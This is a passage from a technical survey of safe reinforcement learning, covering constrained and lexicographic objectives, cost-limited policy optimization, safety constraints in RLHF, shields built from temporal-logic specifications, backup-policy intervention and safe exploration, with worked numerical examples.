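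The theorem applies to a strict ranking. In the example, the highest possible safety return is 0, so a limit of −0.5 is also a near-optimality constraint with a tolerance of 0.5. Adding a return-level tolerance to a lexicographic problem can therefore make the best policy depend on the starting state. A per-state tolerance avoids this because it determines which actions are allowed in the ward regardless of what happens in the lobby.

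A strict ranking also gives up more of the lower-ranked objective. In another example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent can take a short path across an unsafe region or a longer path around it. A strict ranking selects the longer path, as does a limit that allows no time in the unsafe region. A penalty, or a limit above zero, can lead the agent to cut across part of the region. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that permit no trade-off may be less common in practice.

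### Costs that accumulate during training

As in EIPO, the multiplier rises only after a violation, so an algorithm that starts with a random policy may exceed the limit many times during training. The delivery robot in the first table cut through every group for two rounds before it learned to go around them.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an early attempt to keep neural-network policies within a cost limit. At each update, CPO uses the gradients of reward and cost to look for a better policy within the limit. Like PPO, it avoids large changes to the policy in a single update. Estimation errors can still lead to violations, and if the initial policy exceeds the limit, CPO first has to reduce its cost.

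Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, argue that safe exploration should minimize the total cost of all the policies the agent runs while learning. Their method changes how the agent computes each update:

1. It finds a small change to the policy that would make its performance worse.
2. It calculates the gradient for that worse policy.
3. It applies this gradient to the original policy.

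The update thus guards against the possibility that the current policy is worse than it appears. Mani and colleagues analyze the effect for a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution. At the setting they illustrate, their formula gives an update about 30% larger than usual for a bad action three standard deviations from the average, and about 24% smaller than usual for an equally rare good action.

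Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to CPO and three other existing methods: PIDLag, which adjusts the multiplier with a technique from control engineering; CRPO, which reduces cost whenever it is above the limit and otherwise increases reward; and SauteRL, which includes the remaining cost budget in the state. Two tasks required a simulated robot to reach a goal or press buttons with a cost limit of 10, and training lasted 10 million steps. In two others, a four-legged and a two-legged simulated robot had to run without falling. SHAPO improved safety, task performance or both in every comparison, averaged over five training runs.

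SHAPO also reduced the highest single-episode costs, which a limit on expected cost does not directly control. Training PIDLag on the goal task took 100 minutes with SHAPO and 85 without it.

SHAPO does not guarantee that any policy stays within the limit, and it is least cautious when the agent knows least. Mani and colleagues show that keeping the size of the harmful change constant makes the method more pessimistic as data accumulate. At their most common setting, if every step counts as an independent sample, the agent prepares for roughly the 33rd percentile of its possible performance after 1,000 steps and the 8th after 10,000. They consider this desirable because strong pessimism at the start would suppress exploration. A designer who wants to prevent early accidents would have to accept slower learning or add another safeguard.

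### Underestimated costs

A primal-dual method can also exceed its cost limit because the policy exploits errors in a learned safety estimate, as with PSQD. If the estimated cost is too low, the multiplier stays too small.

*COP-Q* tests this on robots that must limit their speed. SACLag, a primal-dual method that uses a single network to estimate cost, exceeded the limit on three of the four robots. Two methods that deliberately overestimate cost, SACLag-UCB and CAL, were safer but learned more slowly. In a harder navigation task with a cost limit of 10 per episode, they cut the cost almost to zero but reached the goals much less effectively than COP-Q.

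COP-Q trains several networks, each of which estimates both safety and reward. It lowers the safety estimate according to how much the networks' safety estimates differ. How much it lowers the reward estimate also depends on how errors in the two estimates are related. If networks that overestimate safety tend to underestimate reward, assuming the worst about both is unnecessarily cautious. For the humanoid robot in a walking task, the correlation between the two estimates averaged −0.41 during early training. At that correlation, COP-Q's formula lowers the reward estimate by about half as much as it would with no correlation.

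In the walking task, a fall ended the episode. The table gives the average number of falls in 1,000 test episodes after training.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |
| Separate networks for safety and reward | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Lower estimate for each objective | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Lower estimate of the sum | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |

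The result for the humanoid is striking, but this test has no cost limit. Its "safety" signal combines staying upright with moving forward, and the only lower-ranked objective is saving energy, so the table does not show that COP-Q keeps a robot upright when falling would let it move faster. When the safety signal recorded only whether the robot was upright, COP-Q was no safer than separate networks, and its training was unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. Many real safety signals also record only whether an accident happened.

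### Staying within the limit from the first episode

*DOPE* keeps every policy within the limit during training, with high probability. Its safe baseline policy must satisfy the limit with room to spare, and the designer must know that policy's expected cost. Let C be the limit on expected cost per episode, Cb the baseline's cost and H the number of steps per episode. Like CUCB-VI, DOPE estimates the unknown quantities, here including costs, with a margin of error for each. It then makes two adjustments to actions that the agent has rarely tried:

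- It raises their estimated cost, so a policy that relies on them has to stay further below the limit.
- It raises their estimated reward by a larger amount, so the agent still has a reason to try them.

DOPE then uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those whose adjusted cost is within the limit. It also assumes the most favorable transition probabilities consistent with the data. This optimism could make a dangerous policy look safe, but DOPE raises the estimated cost enough to cover the possible error.

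For uncertainty about transitions, the reward bonus is H/(C − Cb) times the increase in cost. This ratio resembles the bound on the multiplier, since it divides the largest possible gain in return by the baseline's margin. It reflects how much reward the agent might lose for each unit of cost it has to leave unused. The bonus makes up for that loss, so the agent still has an incentive to explore under the pessimistic constraint.

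At first, the margins of error are so wide that there may be no policy that passes the test, in which case the agent follows the baseline. The number of baseline episodes is proportional to S²AH⁴/(C − Cb)², where S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. One experiment simulates media streaming, where the agent has to keep a buffer of up to 20 packets from running empty but may use a fast connection in at most five of the ten steps per episode on average. The baseline uses it once per episode on average. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 550,000 baseline episodes.

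In this task and in a three-state example, DOPE never violated the limit in 20 runs. OptCMDP, which is optimistic but not pessimistic, violated it substantially. OptPess-LP, an earlier method with a similar guarantee, also stayed within the limit but still mostly followed the baseline after DOPE had stopped doing so. A less cautious baseline reduced DOPE's regret only moderately.

With a near-optimality constraint, the baseline's margin cannot exceed ε. If the margin in the streaming task were 0.5 instead of 4, the same formula would give about 35 million baseline episodes. The designer would also need a baseline already within ε of the best possible safety. The method does not apply at ε = 0.

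Like StepMix's guarantee, DOPE's covers only the expected result of each policy and assumes that there are few enough states and actions to list.

### Convergence of the last policy

Constraint violations may not matter when an algorithm trains in a simulator, but the designer still needs a single policy to use afterward. Lu and colleagues prove that a modified primal-dual method converges to such a policy. They add a small entropy bonus to the reward, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so that the policy changes smoothly with λ instead of switching abruptly between actions.

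If the entropy bonus in the corridor has a weight of 0.1, the multiplier settles at about 0.96. The policy then cuts through once in 56 encounters and goes around in the rest, so it meets the limit exactly without a mixture of stored policies.

The proof bounds how many policy updates the algorithm needs to bring both the loss of reward and the violation of the constraint below a chosen error. One version of the algorithm nearly solves the problem for each λ before adjusting λ. Halving the error then multiplies the bound by 4, ignoring logarithmic factors. A simpler version updates the policy once for each change in λ, and halving the error multiplies its bound by 32, or by about 11 if training starts from a nearly optimal policy for the initial λ. The factor is 1,024 for a 2024 method by Müller and colleagues, which handles only tasks of fixed length. These are worst-case bounds, so the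 methods may differ less in practice.

Many earlier proofs required the agent to have some chance of starting in every state, which is rarely true of a robot. Lu and colleagues do not need this assumption, though they still rely on Slater's condition. Their final policy may violate the limit by up to the chosen error. A designer can compensate by tightening the limit by the same amount, as long as some policy can still satisfy the tightened limit. With a near-optimality constraint, the error must therefore be smaller than ε.

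### Limits on harm in language models

Developers also use constrained training to make language models helpful but not harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2024) maximizes a score for helpfulness while keeping the expected safety cost below a limit.

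Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe a general version of this problem. The model maximizes one or more scores, subject to a minimum average for each of the others. A penalty with weight β also discourages it from moving too far from a reference model, usually the version from before RLHF. For a fixed λ and a single safety score, the best policy gives response y to prompt x with probability proportional to

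π_ref(y|x) · exp((helpfulness + λ · harmlessness) / β)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and the developer shifts the harmlessness score so that the required average is zero.

Suppose the model receives a risky request. A full answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and a cautious answer scores 1 on both. The reference model gives each answer half of the time, and β is 1. With λ = 0, the model gives the full answer 73% of the time, for an average harmlessness of −1.9. Raising λ to about 0.52 brings average harmlessness to zero and reduces full answers to 25%, which is the most the constraint allows.

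Safe RLHF makes a few updates to the language model, adjusts λ and repeats. Li and colleagues object that the final model, the one the developer releases, may not converge. They illustrate this with a problem that has two variables, one updated to raise their product and the other to lower it. Ordinary gradient steps circle the solution and slowly move away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per update, or 145-fold after 1,000 updates.

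Li and colleagues' algorithm first predicts the next values of the policy and the multiplier from the latest gradients. It then returns to the previous values and makes the actual update using the predicted ones, which dampens the circling. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if the algorithm can choose any probability for every response. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets close, with a remaining gap that depends on errors in the estimates and on which policies the network can represent.

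The averaging problem remains even after convergence, because the constraint averages over prompts as well as responses. If only one prompt in ten is risky and the answers to all the others score 1 for harmlessness, the model satisfies the limit even if it fully answers every risky request. The multiplier can then stay at zero, so that training does not discourage harmful answers. A developer can avoid this by scoring harmless prompts exactly zero, so that only risky requests count toward the limit.

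## Shielding and intervention by a backup policy

A shield checks each action separately and blocks those that could lead to a violation, whereas a limit on expected cost allows good outcomes to make up for bad ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training, so it protects the agent from the start of training, whichever learning algorithm the agent uses.

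### From a specification to a shield

The designer writes the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to true-or-false statements so that they can describe sequences of events. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing a certain action three times in a row.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 liters and must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the inflow valve must also stay in position for at least three seconds each time it opens or closes.

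The designer also supplies an abstract model, which lists what can happen after each action but not how likely it is. For the tank, the model specifies that 1 to 2 liters flow in per second while the valve is open, and that 0 to 1 liters flow out. The model can be much simpler than the real environment, as long as it includes every possible change in the water level. It can leave out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn to reduce.

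An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment chooses their worst possible consequences. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in this region.

The tank's game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters and the level must stay below 100. If more than 2 liters per second can flow in, the model is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

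### Solving the game on a frozen lake

The frozen lake with 16 squares is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a move can take the agent in the intended direction or to either side, but never backward, and an agent that moves into the edge stays where it is. Each action then rules out only the opposite direction. If two of the squares next to the agent are dangerous, no action rules out both, so the agent cannot guarantee its safety.

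The algorithm marks such squares as lost and treats them as dangerous in the next round. It stops when a round adds no new squares.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Start | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Row 2 | Lost in round 5 | Hole | Lost in round 1 | Hole |
| Row 3 | Lost in round 4 | Lost in round 3 | Lost in round 2 | Hole |
| Row 4 | Hole | Lost in round 4 | Lost in round 5 | Goal |

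Only the top row and the goal remain. In the top row, the shield allows only moving up against the edge, because every other action could move the agent down a row. The agent may slide left and right along the row, but it never falls into a hole or reaches the goal. If the ice were not slippery, the shield would block only moves into the holes.

### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield, one of which is before the agent chooses an action. This preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, which is known as action masking. The agent then learns in an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, so algorithms that converge in MDPs still converge. The agent may also have to observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open.

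A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces unsafe choices. It can also protect a policy that has already finished training. During training, the agent needs feedback on the action that the shield replaced, which can be either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. The second option gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. With either option, the final policy may still propose them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

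The agent can also rank several actions and let the shield carry out the highest-ranked safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

Projection keeps more of the agent's original choice. For a policy that chooses at random, it removes the forbidden actions and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the delivery robot waits with probability 0.2, goes around with probability 0.3 and cuts through with probability 0.5, removing the last action raises the other two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) projects onto only the safest actions, so the robot would always wait. For continuous actions, projection usually chooses the closest permitted action, such as a slightly smaller steering angle.

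Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing into walls at the end of training. Computing the shields for the grids, the car and the tank took about two seconds or less. The specifications for these shields involved only a few quantities, such as whether a wall was within 60 pixels on each side of the car.

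### Limiting the probability of a violation

A shield that rules out every possible accident may leave the agent with nothing useful to do, as on the frozen lake. Probabilistic shields permit some risk, but they require transition probabilities as well as a list of possible transitions.

Suppose an agent on the lake moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. The square below the start is a losing position in the game, but an agent that follows the safest policy from there has only about a 0.03% chance of ever falling in. A shield could allow every action after which the safest policy has at most a 1% chance of failure. The agent could then leave the top row and reach the goal with a total risk of about 0.6%.

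In row 3, column 3, even the safest action has a 2.2% risk, so the designer also has to decide what the shield does when no action meets the limit. The 0.6% figure assumes that the agent then takes the safest action.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar limit as an action mask in small grid worlds with lava. Its software automatically generates the model from the environment. In tests with limits of 1% and 0.1%, the shield kept the agent at least a certain distance from the lava, and that distance depended on the limit.

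Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. On the lake, an agent that kept taking actions with a small permitted risk would eventually fall in. Small risks add up, as small losses do under a per-state tolerance.

Heck and colleagues prove that any shield that always keeps the total risk within a limit must interfere with some policies that already satisfy the limit. In their example, the agent moves at random to one of two states, each with a safe action and an action that leads to a violation. The limit on the total probability of a violation is 50%, so a policy may take the dangerous action in either state, but not in both. When the agent arrives in one state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. Similarly, when the delivery robot had a limit on expected safety, the right behavior in the lobby depended on its behavior in the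 ward, and vice versa.

A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the rest of the policy. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behavior elsewhere, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no risk. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behavior elsewhere and counts the risk the agent has already taken. It gives a weaker guarantee, and in the experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. They also construct shields step by step from records of earlier histories and actions. These shields guarantee that risk stays within the limit and permit more actions than the pessimistic shield, but they may need many records.

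### Shields that learn their model

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. The agent estimates a range for each probability from its own experience. After every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm computes a new shield, assuming the worst probabilities within each range.

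The shield permits an action if the agent can then keep the chance of a violation over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest. This second rule defines a permitted action set with a per-state tolerance of 0.01, except that the values come from a model. Almost every decision uses the second rule at the start of training, when the ranges are wide.

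In 5% of training steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. The delivery robot would therefore still cut through some groups of people, as under lexicographic Q-learning. Brorholt and colleagues accept this risk because the shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has rarely tried. When they limited random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped exploring after finding one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones.

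The table shows results for two of the environments, averaged over 100 training runs. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other riskier but more rewarding. In Gravity, it must collect rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it. The percentages are the final policy's chance of a violation per episode.

| Shield's lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: violations | Gravity: reward | Gravity: violations |
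|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The unshielded agent received a penalty for violations, but the other rewards outweighed it. A shield with a short lookahead helped little in Crossroads because the agent commits to a road long before most of the danger appears. In Gravity, a longer lookahead reduced violations but also eliminated most of the reward.

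In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the final policy had violations in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit on individual actions. Assuming the worst did not always make the agent safer there, because the agent first found an imperfect route and its experience on that route narrowed the probability ranges. The route then looked safer than unexplored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it.

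In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a neural network learns the shield's decisions, so the agent doesn't have to consult a model before each action. The network scores each action between 0 and 1 according to the worst harm it could make unavoidable. The agent may choose any action that scores at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring ones if none does. It maximizes its own reward among these permitted actions.

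In the test world, the agent has two steps to bring water to anyone who asks for it. If the water is poisoned, spending the first step on the agent's own task causes no immediate harm but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it, so the network permits only replacing the water. Over 486 episodes in an experiment that also included a speech task, the agent caused no avoidable harm, and its decisions matched those of a shield computed from a model. Avoidable failures occurred when Balogh removed the lookahead.

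The network scores only 27 predefined types of situation in the water world, and the guarantee requires a correct model of each action's effects. A learned shield takes less computation to run, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are harmful.

### A specification or a learned return

A shield and PSQD both restrict the agent to a set of actions, and the agent chooses among them using the lower-priority objective. The two sets can be identical. Suppose Q1 is minus the probability that the agent will ever violate the specification if it acts as safely as possible after its next action. In the winning region, the best Q1 is zero. If the model contains exactly the transitions that can occur, the shield permits exactly the actions whose Q1 is zero, as does PSQD with a per-state tolerance of zero.

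A shield requires the designer to write a specification and a model, but the agent does not have to experience an accident to learn what to avoid. PSQD needs only a safety reward and experience, but it offers no protection while the agent is learning Q1. A designer can realistically model a water tank, but few could list everything that people in a corridor might do. If the list is too short, the shield may permit a dangerous action, and if it is too long, the robot may never move.

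A specification also divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. It can forbid the robot from touching anyone, but it does not rank a light touch above a violent collision unless the designer adds separate rules. Q1 can express such differences. Its permitted set also always contains at least the best action, whereas a basic shield has no permitted action once the agent is outside the winning region. However, temporal logic can easily express rules about sequences, such as the three-second rule for the valve. To learn that rule through Q1, the agent would need the time since the last change in its state.

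### Handing control to a backup policy

Some methods use a safety critic, a learned estimate of future failures, to decide when a second policy, the recovery policy, should take over. Srinivasan and colleagues used a safety critic in 2020, and Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2021) combined one with a separate recovery policy. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) object in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that a critic must be trained on unsafe transitions to learn how dangerous actions are.

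These methods intervene when the estimated risk is too high. SAILR, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), instead compares the risk with that of a backup policy. The backup policy must be safe from the agent's starting state, but it may perform the task badly. For the delivery robot, the backup could be to stop and wait.

Let C(s, a) be the estimated discounted probability of an accident if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy then takes over. Let C(s, μ) be the estimate if the backup policy μ also chooses the current action. SAILR intervenes when

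C(s, a) − C(s, μ) > η

The left-hand side is an advantage measured in risk, so a positive value means the action is more dangerous than the backup's choice. If the backup policy is the safest one and the estimates are exact, the rule sets a tolerance of η on safety in each state. A weaker backup policy can make the rule looser or stricter, because it lowers the standard of comparison but also raises the estimated risk of actions that lead to states it handles badly.

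Like PSQD, SAILR uses estimated values and a tolerance, but like a shield, it has protection in place before the agent learns the task. It doesn't need a list of every possible transition, but it needs estimates for the backup policy before training starts.

### Where the backup policy cannot help

The table compares SAILR with a fixed limit on risk in two invented situations for the delivery robot. In the second, people are closing in from all sides, and an accident is likely whatever the robot does.

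| Situation | Action | Estimated risk | Risk compared with waiting | SAILR, η = 0.05 | Fixed limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor | Wait | 0.01 | 0 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Quiet corridor | Go around | 0.03 | +0.02 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Quiet corridor | Cut through | 0.40 | +0.39 | Backup | Backup |
| Closing crowd | Wait | 0.90 | 0 | Permitted | Backup |
| Closing crowd | Go around | 0.85 | −0.05 | Permitted | Backup |
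| Closing crowd | Cut through | 0.97 | +0.07 | Backup | Backup |

When the crowd is closing in, the fixed limit triggers the backup policy whatever action the robot proposes, so the robot waits even though going around is slightly safer. SAILR lets the robot go around, and the robot may learn a better response from the result than the backup policy's.

During training, an intervention ends the episode for the learner and gives it a penalty, so an ordinary algorithm such as PPO learns to avoid interventions and the agent can later run without the backup policy. This can fail if a rewarding route leads to a state where every action triggers an intervention. The agent may learn to take that route despite the penalty, because the reward comes earlier and discounting makes a distant penalty small. No fixed penalty prevents this in every task. With η of zero or more, SAILR prevents the problem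 by always leaving at least one action that does not trigger an intervention.

### How much risk the rule can add

As in planning with slack, the effects of individual actions add up to a discounted sum. Here, each effect is the difference in risk between the action taken and the backup policy's choice. When SAILR intervenes, the backup policy chooses the action, so the difference is zero on average. For any other action, the difference is at most η.

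If the risk estimates are exact, the agent's total discounted accident probability is therefore at most

backup policy's probability + η/(1 − γ)

When the tolerance per action, η, is 0, the agent is at least as safe as the backup policy, however poor the agent's own choices are. With γ = 0.95, a tolerance of 0.05 could add 100 percentage points to the backup policy's risk, so the bound guarantees nothing. To add at most one percentage point, η would have to be 0.0005 or less.

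Estimates may also be too low. Wagener and colleagues use σ for the largest amount by which an estimate can fall short of the risk implied by the estimates one step later. The last term then becomes (σ + η)/(1 − γ), so small errors can add as much to it as the tolerance η.

The policy that later runs without the backup has a similar bound, with an extra term for how far training stopped short of the optimum. It may also get a lower return than the best policy because the agent cannot explore beyond an intervention. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this loss is at most 2P/(1 − γ) plus the same extra term, where P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.05, and ignoring the extra term, the agent could lose up to 10 out of a maximum return of 100.

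### SAILR's experiments

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first, a point robot, earned reward for moving quickly around a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 units of a vertical center line. Its backup policy braked. The second, a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah, had to keep part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. One of its backup policies used a model to plan 16 steps ahead.

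On the point robot, SAILR did better than a primal-dual method, a version of that method with a safety critic, and CPO in reward, final safety and safety during training. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training, and its final performance was comparable to that of CPO.

A simpler rule for the half-cheetah checked only whether the next step would violate the height limits. It prevented all violations during training, but the final policy was consistently unsafe when run without the rule. Wagener and colleagues suspect that in some states every action triggered an intervention, so the agent did not learn to avoid those states. A rule that planned further ahead solved the problem.

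The theoretical bound does not explain these results well. The tolerance was 0.2 for the half-cheetah with the planning rule and 0.08 for the point robot when a neural network estimated the risk. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows these tolerances to add 20 and 8 to the accident probability, which cannot exceed 1. The agent did not use the full tolerance at every step.

The risk estimates also started to rise before the robot reached the unsafe region, which gave the backup policy time to act. When Wagener and colleagues removed this margin on the point robot, only the version with an accurate model achieved high reward while training safely. The version whose model had half the correct mass had a growing number of violations.

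The neural network learned from 10 million state-action pairs spread evenly over their range. Collecting this data is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to start many trials at high speed beside the boundary. Unless the designer has a reliable model or a well-understood backup policy, SAILR moves much of the dangerous learning to an earlier stage.

### Learning only from safe behavior

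Lim and colleagues avoid estimating risk during training. Safe-Support Q-learning collects all its data with a behavior policy that the designer trusts to stay in safe states. The policy doesn't have to perform the task well, but it has to vary its actions enough for the agent to learn which ones earn more reward. The designer can write this policy by hand, adapt an existing controller or train it to imitate safe records. A policy trained by imitation may make unsafe mistakes, so Lim and colleagues use it only to learn from the existing records, not to collect new data.

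The final policy can do better than the behavior policy by choosing its best actions more often. It selects actions with probability

π(a|s) ∝ b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where b is approximately the behavior policy and λ controls how closely the final policy follows it. PSQD uses a similar formula, but with indicators of 0 or 1 in place of b. The Q-values take the same weighting into account at later steps, which discourages the agent from relying on actions that the behavior policy rarely takes.

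For discrete actions, b gives every action a small positive probability, even if the behavior policy never takes it. This is harmless while the behavior policy collects data, but it can affect the final policy. Suppose the delivery robot's behavior policy waits or goes around equally often, and b adds a 1% chance of a random action. The robot never tries cutting through, so that action's entry in a table of Q-values stays at its initial value of 0. If waiting and going around have values of 1 and 4 and λ = 1, the final policy cuts through with a probability of 0.01%. But if the reward includes a time penalty that lowers both learned values by 10, the untried action has the highest value, and its probability rises to 72%. Setting the probability of untried actions to zero, as PSQD does with forbidden ones, would prevent this.

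Lim and colleagues tested the method on the frozen lake and on CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, with five training runs for each result. On the frozen lake, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning from the same behavior policy. In CartPole with discrete actions, it reached the best possible performance, while most comparison methods failed or were unstable. Among policies that earned the maximum return of 500, its policies kept the pole closest to upright.

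The method did less well with continuous actions when the behavior policy imitated recorded data. The imitation was imperfect, and the agent became too cautious to perform well. The agent also cannot discover a useful action that the behavior policy never takes. If that policy always waits for groups of people, the delivery robot will not learn that it could safely go around them.

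## Exploring with a safe way back: from return policies to policy priors

An agent can explore beyond trusted behavior if it always keeps a fallback, such as a route back to where it started or an older policy that can take over. Exploration is then the lower-priority objective, and the agent may pursue it only while it still has such a fallback.

### A policy for getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by whether the agent could return home if it were recalled at a random moment. An exploration policy is δ-safe if a second policy, the return policy, can then bring the agent back to its home state with probability at least δ. (This δ is unrelated to the slack δ in planning.) For a helicopter learning to fly, δ = 0.98 means at least a 98% chance of landing safely when its owner recalls it.

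The agent has to choose one return policy without knowing its environment exactly. Suppose two ramps lead back to the delivery robot's charging station, and the robot knows that one will collapse under its weight but doesn't know which. A safe way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a planner can check efficiently. The planner works in two steps:

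1. It finds the return policy with the best chance of getting home from each state. This is an ordinary MDP in which reaching home earns 1 and actions with uncertain results carry a penalty. The value v(s) of this policy is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from state s.
2. It finds the exploration policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus, while the average of v over the possible recall moments, less a further penalty for uncertainty, stays at or above δ. This is a constrained MDP.

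The value of the return policy therefore plays the same role as Q1 in the lexicographic methods. The planner computes it first, and it limits what the agent may do for the lower-priority objective. But δ is a fixed limit, so it may be unattainable. The constraint also covers the whole exploration policy, so all the small risks in a plan count toward one limit, unlike losses under a per-state tolerance. However, the agent replans after every step, and each plan has its own permitted risk.

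### Why an average model is not enough

In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid world, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of only the adjacent squares. In one case, the way back crosses an unseen square that would block the agent at one of the five possible heights, so the true chance of getting home is 80%.

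A planner that averages over the possible heights gets this wrong. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, if the square is too high, the hundredth attempt fails like the first. Moldovan and Abbeel's penalty for this move is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, so the value of trying until it works is

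v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2 · v, which gives v = 0.6

This estimate is conservative, at twice the true risk of failure. With δ = 1, the agent avoided this part of the grid even though the exploration bonuses were much higher there, but it entered when δ was low enough.

In randomly generated grids, agents with the safety constraint explored a larger fraction of the squares than agents without it, because the unconstrained ones got stuck in places they could not climb out of. A simulated Mars rover could get stuck in the same way, because it could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It explored an area of 2 by 1 kilometers for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much each run reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as the fall in the entropy of the height map.

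| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied a limit of 0.98 to the averaged model did no better. At δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible. Safe planning at δ = 0.98 took about 6 seconds per step, compared with 1.6 seconds for unconstrained planning.

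These results show that caution can help exploration where mistakes are permanent, but an action that allows a safe return can still cause harm. A delivery robot that drives through a group of people can still return to its charging station, so its action satisfies the return condition. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can also require a minimum expected reward, which a designer could use to account for injuries.

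*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) combines the two requirements. The agent must be able to return to a known safe set without violating its constraints, whichever of the plausible dynamics is true. While meeting this condition, it follows an optimistic plan toward informative states. If the real trajectory differs from the planned one, the agent learns from the difference.

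### Expanding the set of safe policies

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) replaces the return policy with a set of policies already known to be safe. The agent must keep its expected cost per episode within a limit d, and it starts with at least one policy that does so.

The agent learns a model from its experience that outputs a prediction of the next state, μ(s, a), and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is, σ(s, a). Dynamics count as plausible if their predictions are within β · σ(s, a) of μ(s, a) everywhere, where β sets the width of the margin. In the practical version, a policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the limit even under the worst plausible dynamics.

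Suppose the delivery robot's limit on expected cost is 10. A policy that uses a new corridor has an expected cost of 6 according to the model's best prediction, but 13 in the worst plausible case, so the robot isn't allowed to run it. After more trips with permitted policies, the robot can better predict how it brakes and turns. If the worst case falls to 9, the policy joins the safe set.

An agent that pursued only the task reward might settle on the best policy in its current safe set and stop collecting the data needed to add a better one to that set. ActSafe therefore ignores the task reward for a fixed number of episodes and runs the safe policy that it expects to pass through the most uncertain states and actions. It then maximizes the task reward within the enlarged safe set.

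The theory guarantees, with high probability, that every episode's policy meets the cost limit. After enough episodes, the final policy is also within ε of the best one the agent could reach by expanding its initial set. A better policy may exist, but the agent cannot reach it if every path to it goes through policies the agent cannot show to be safe. The bound on the number of episodes needed grows with 1/ε² and with the sixth power of the episode length.

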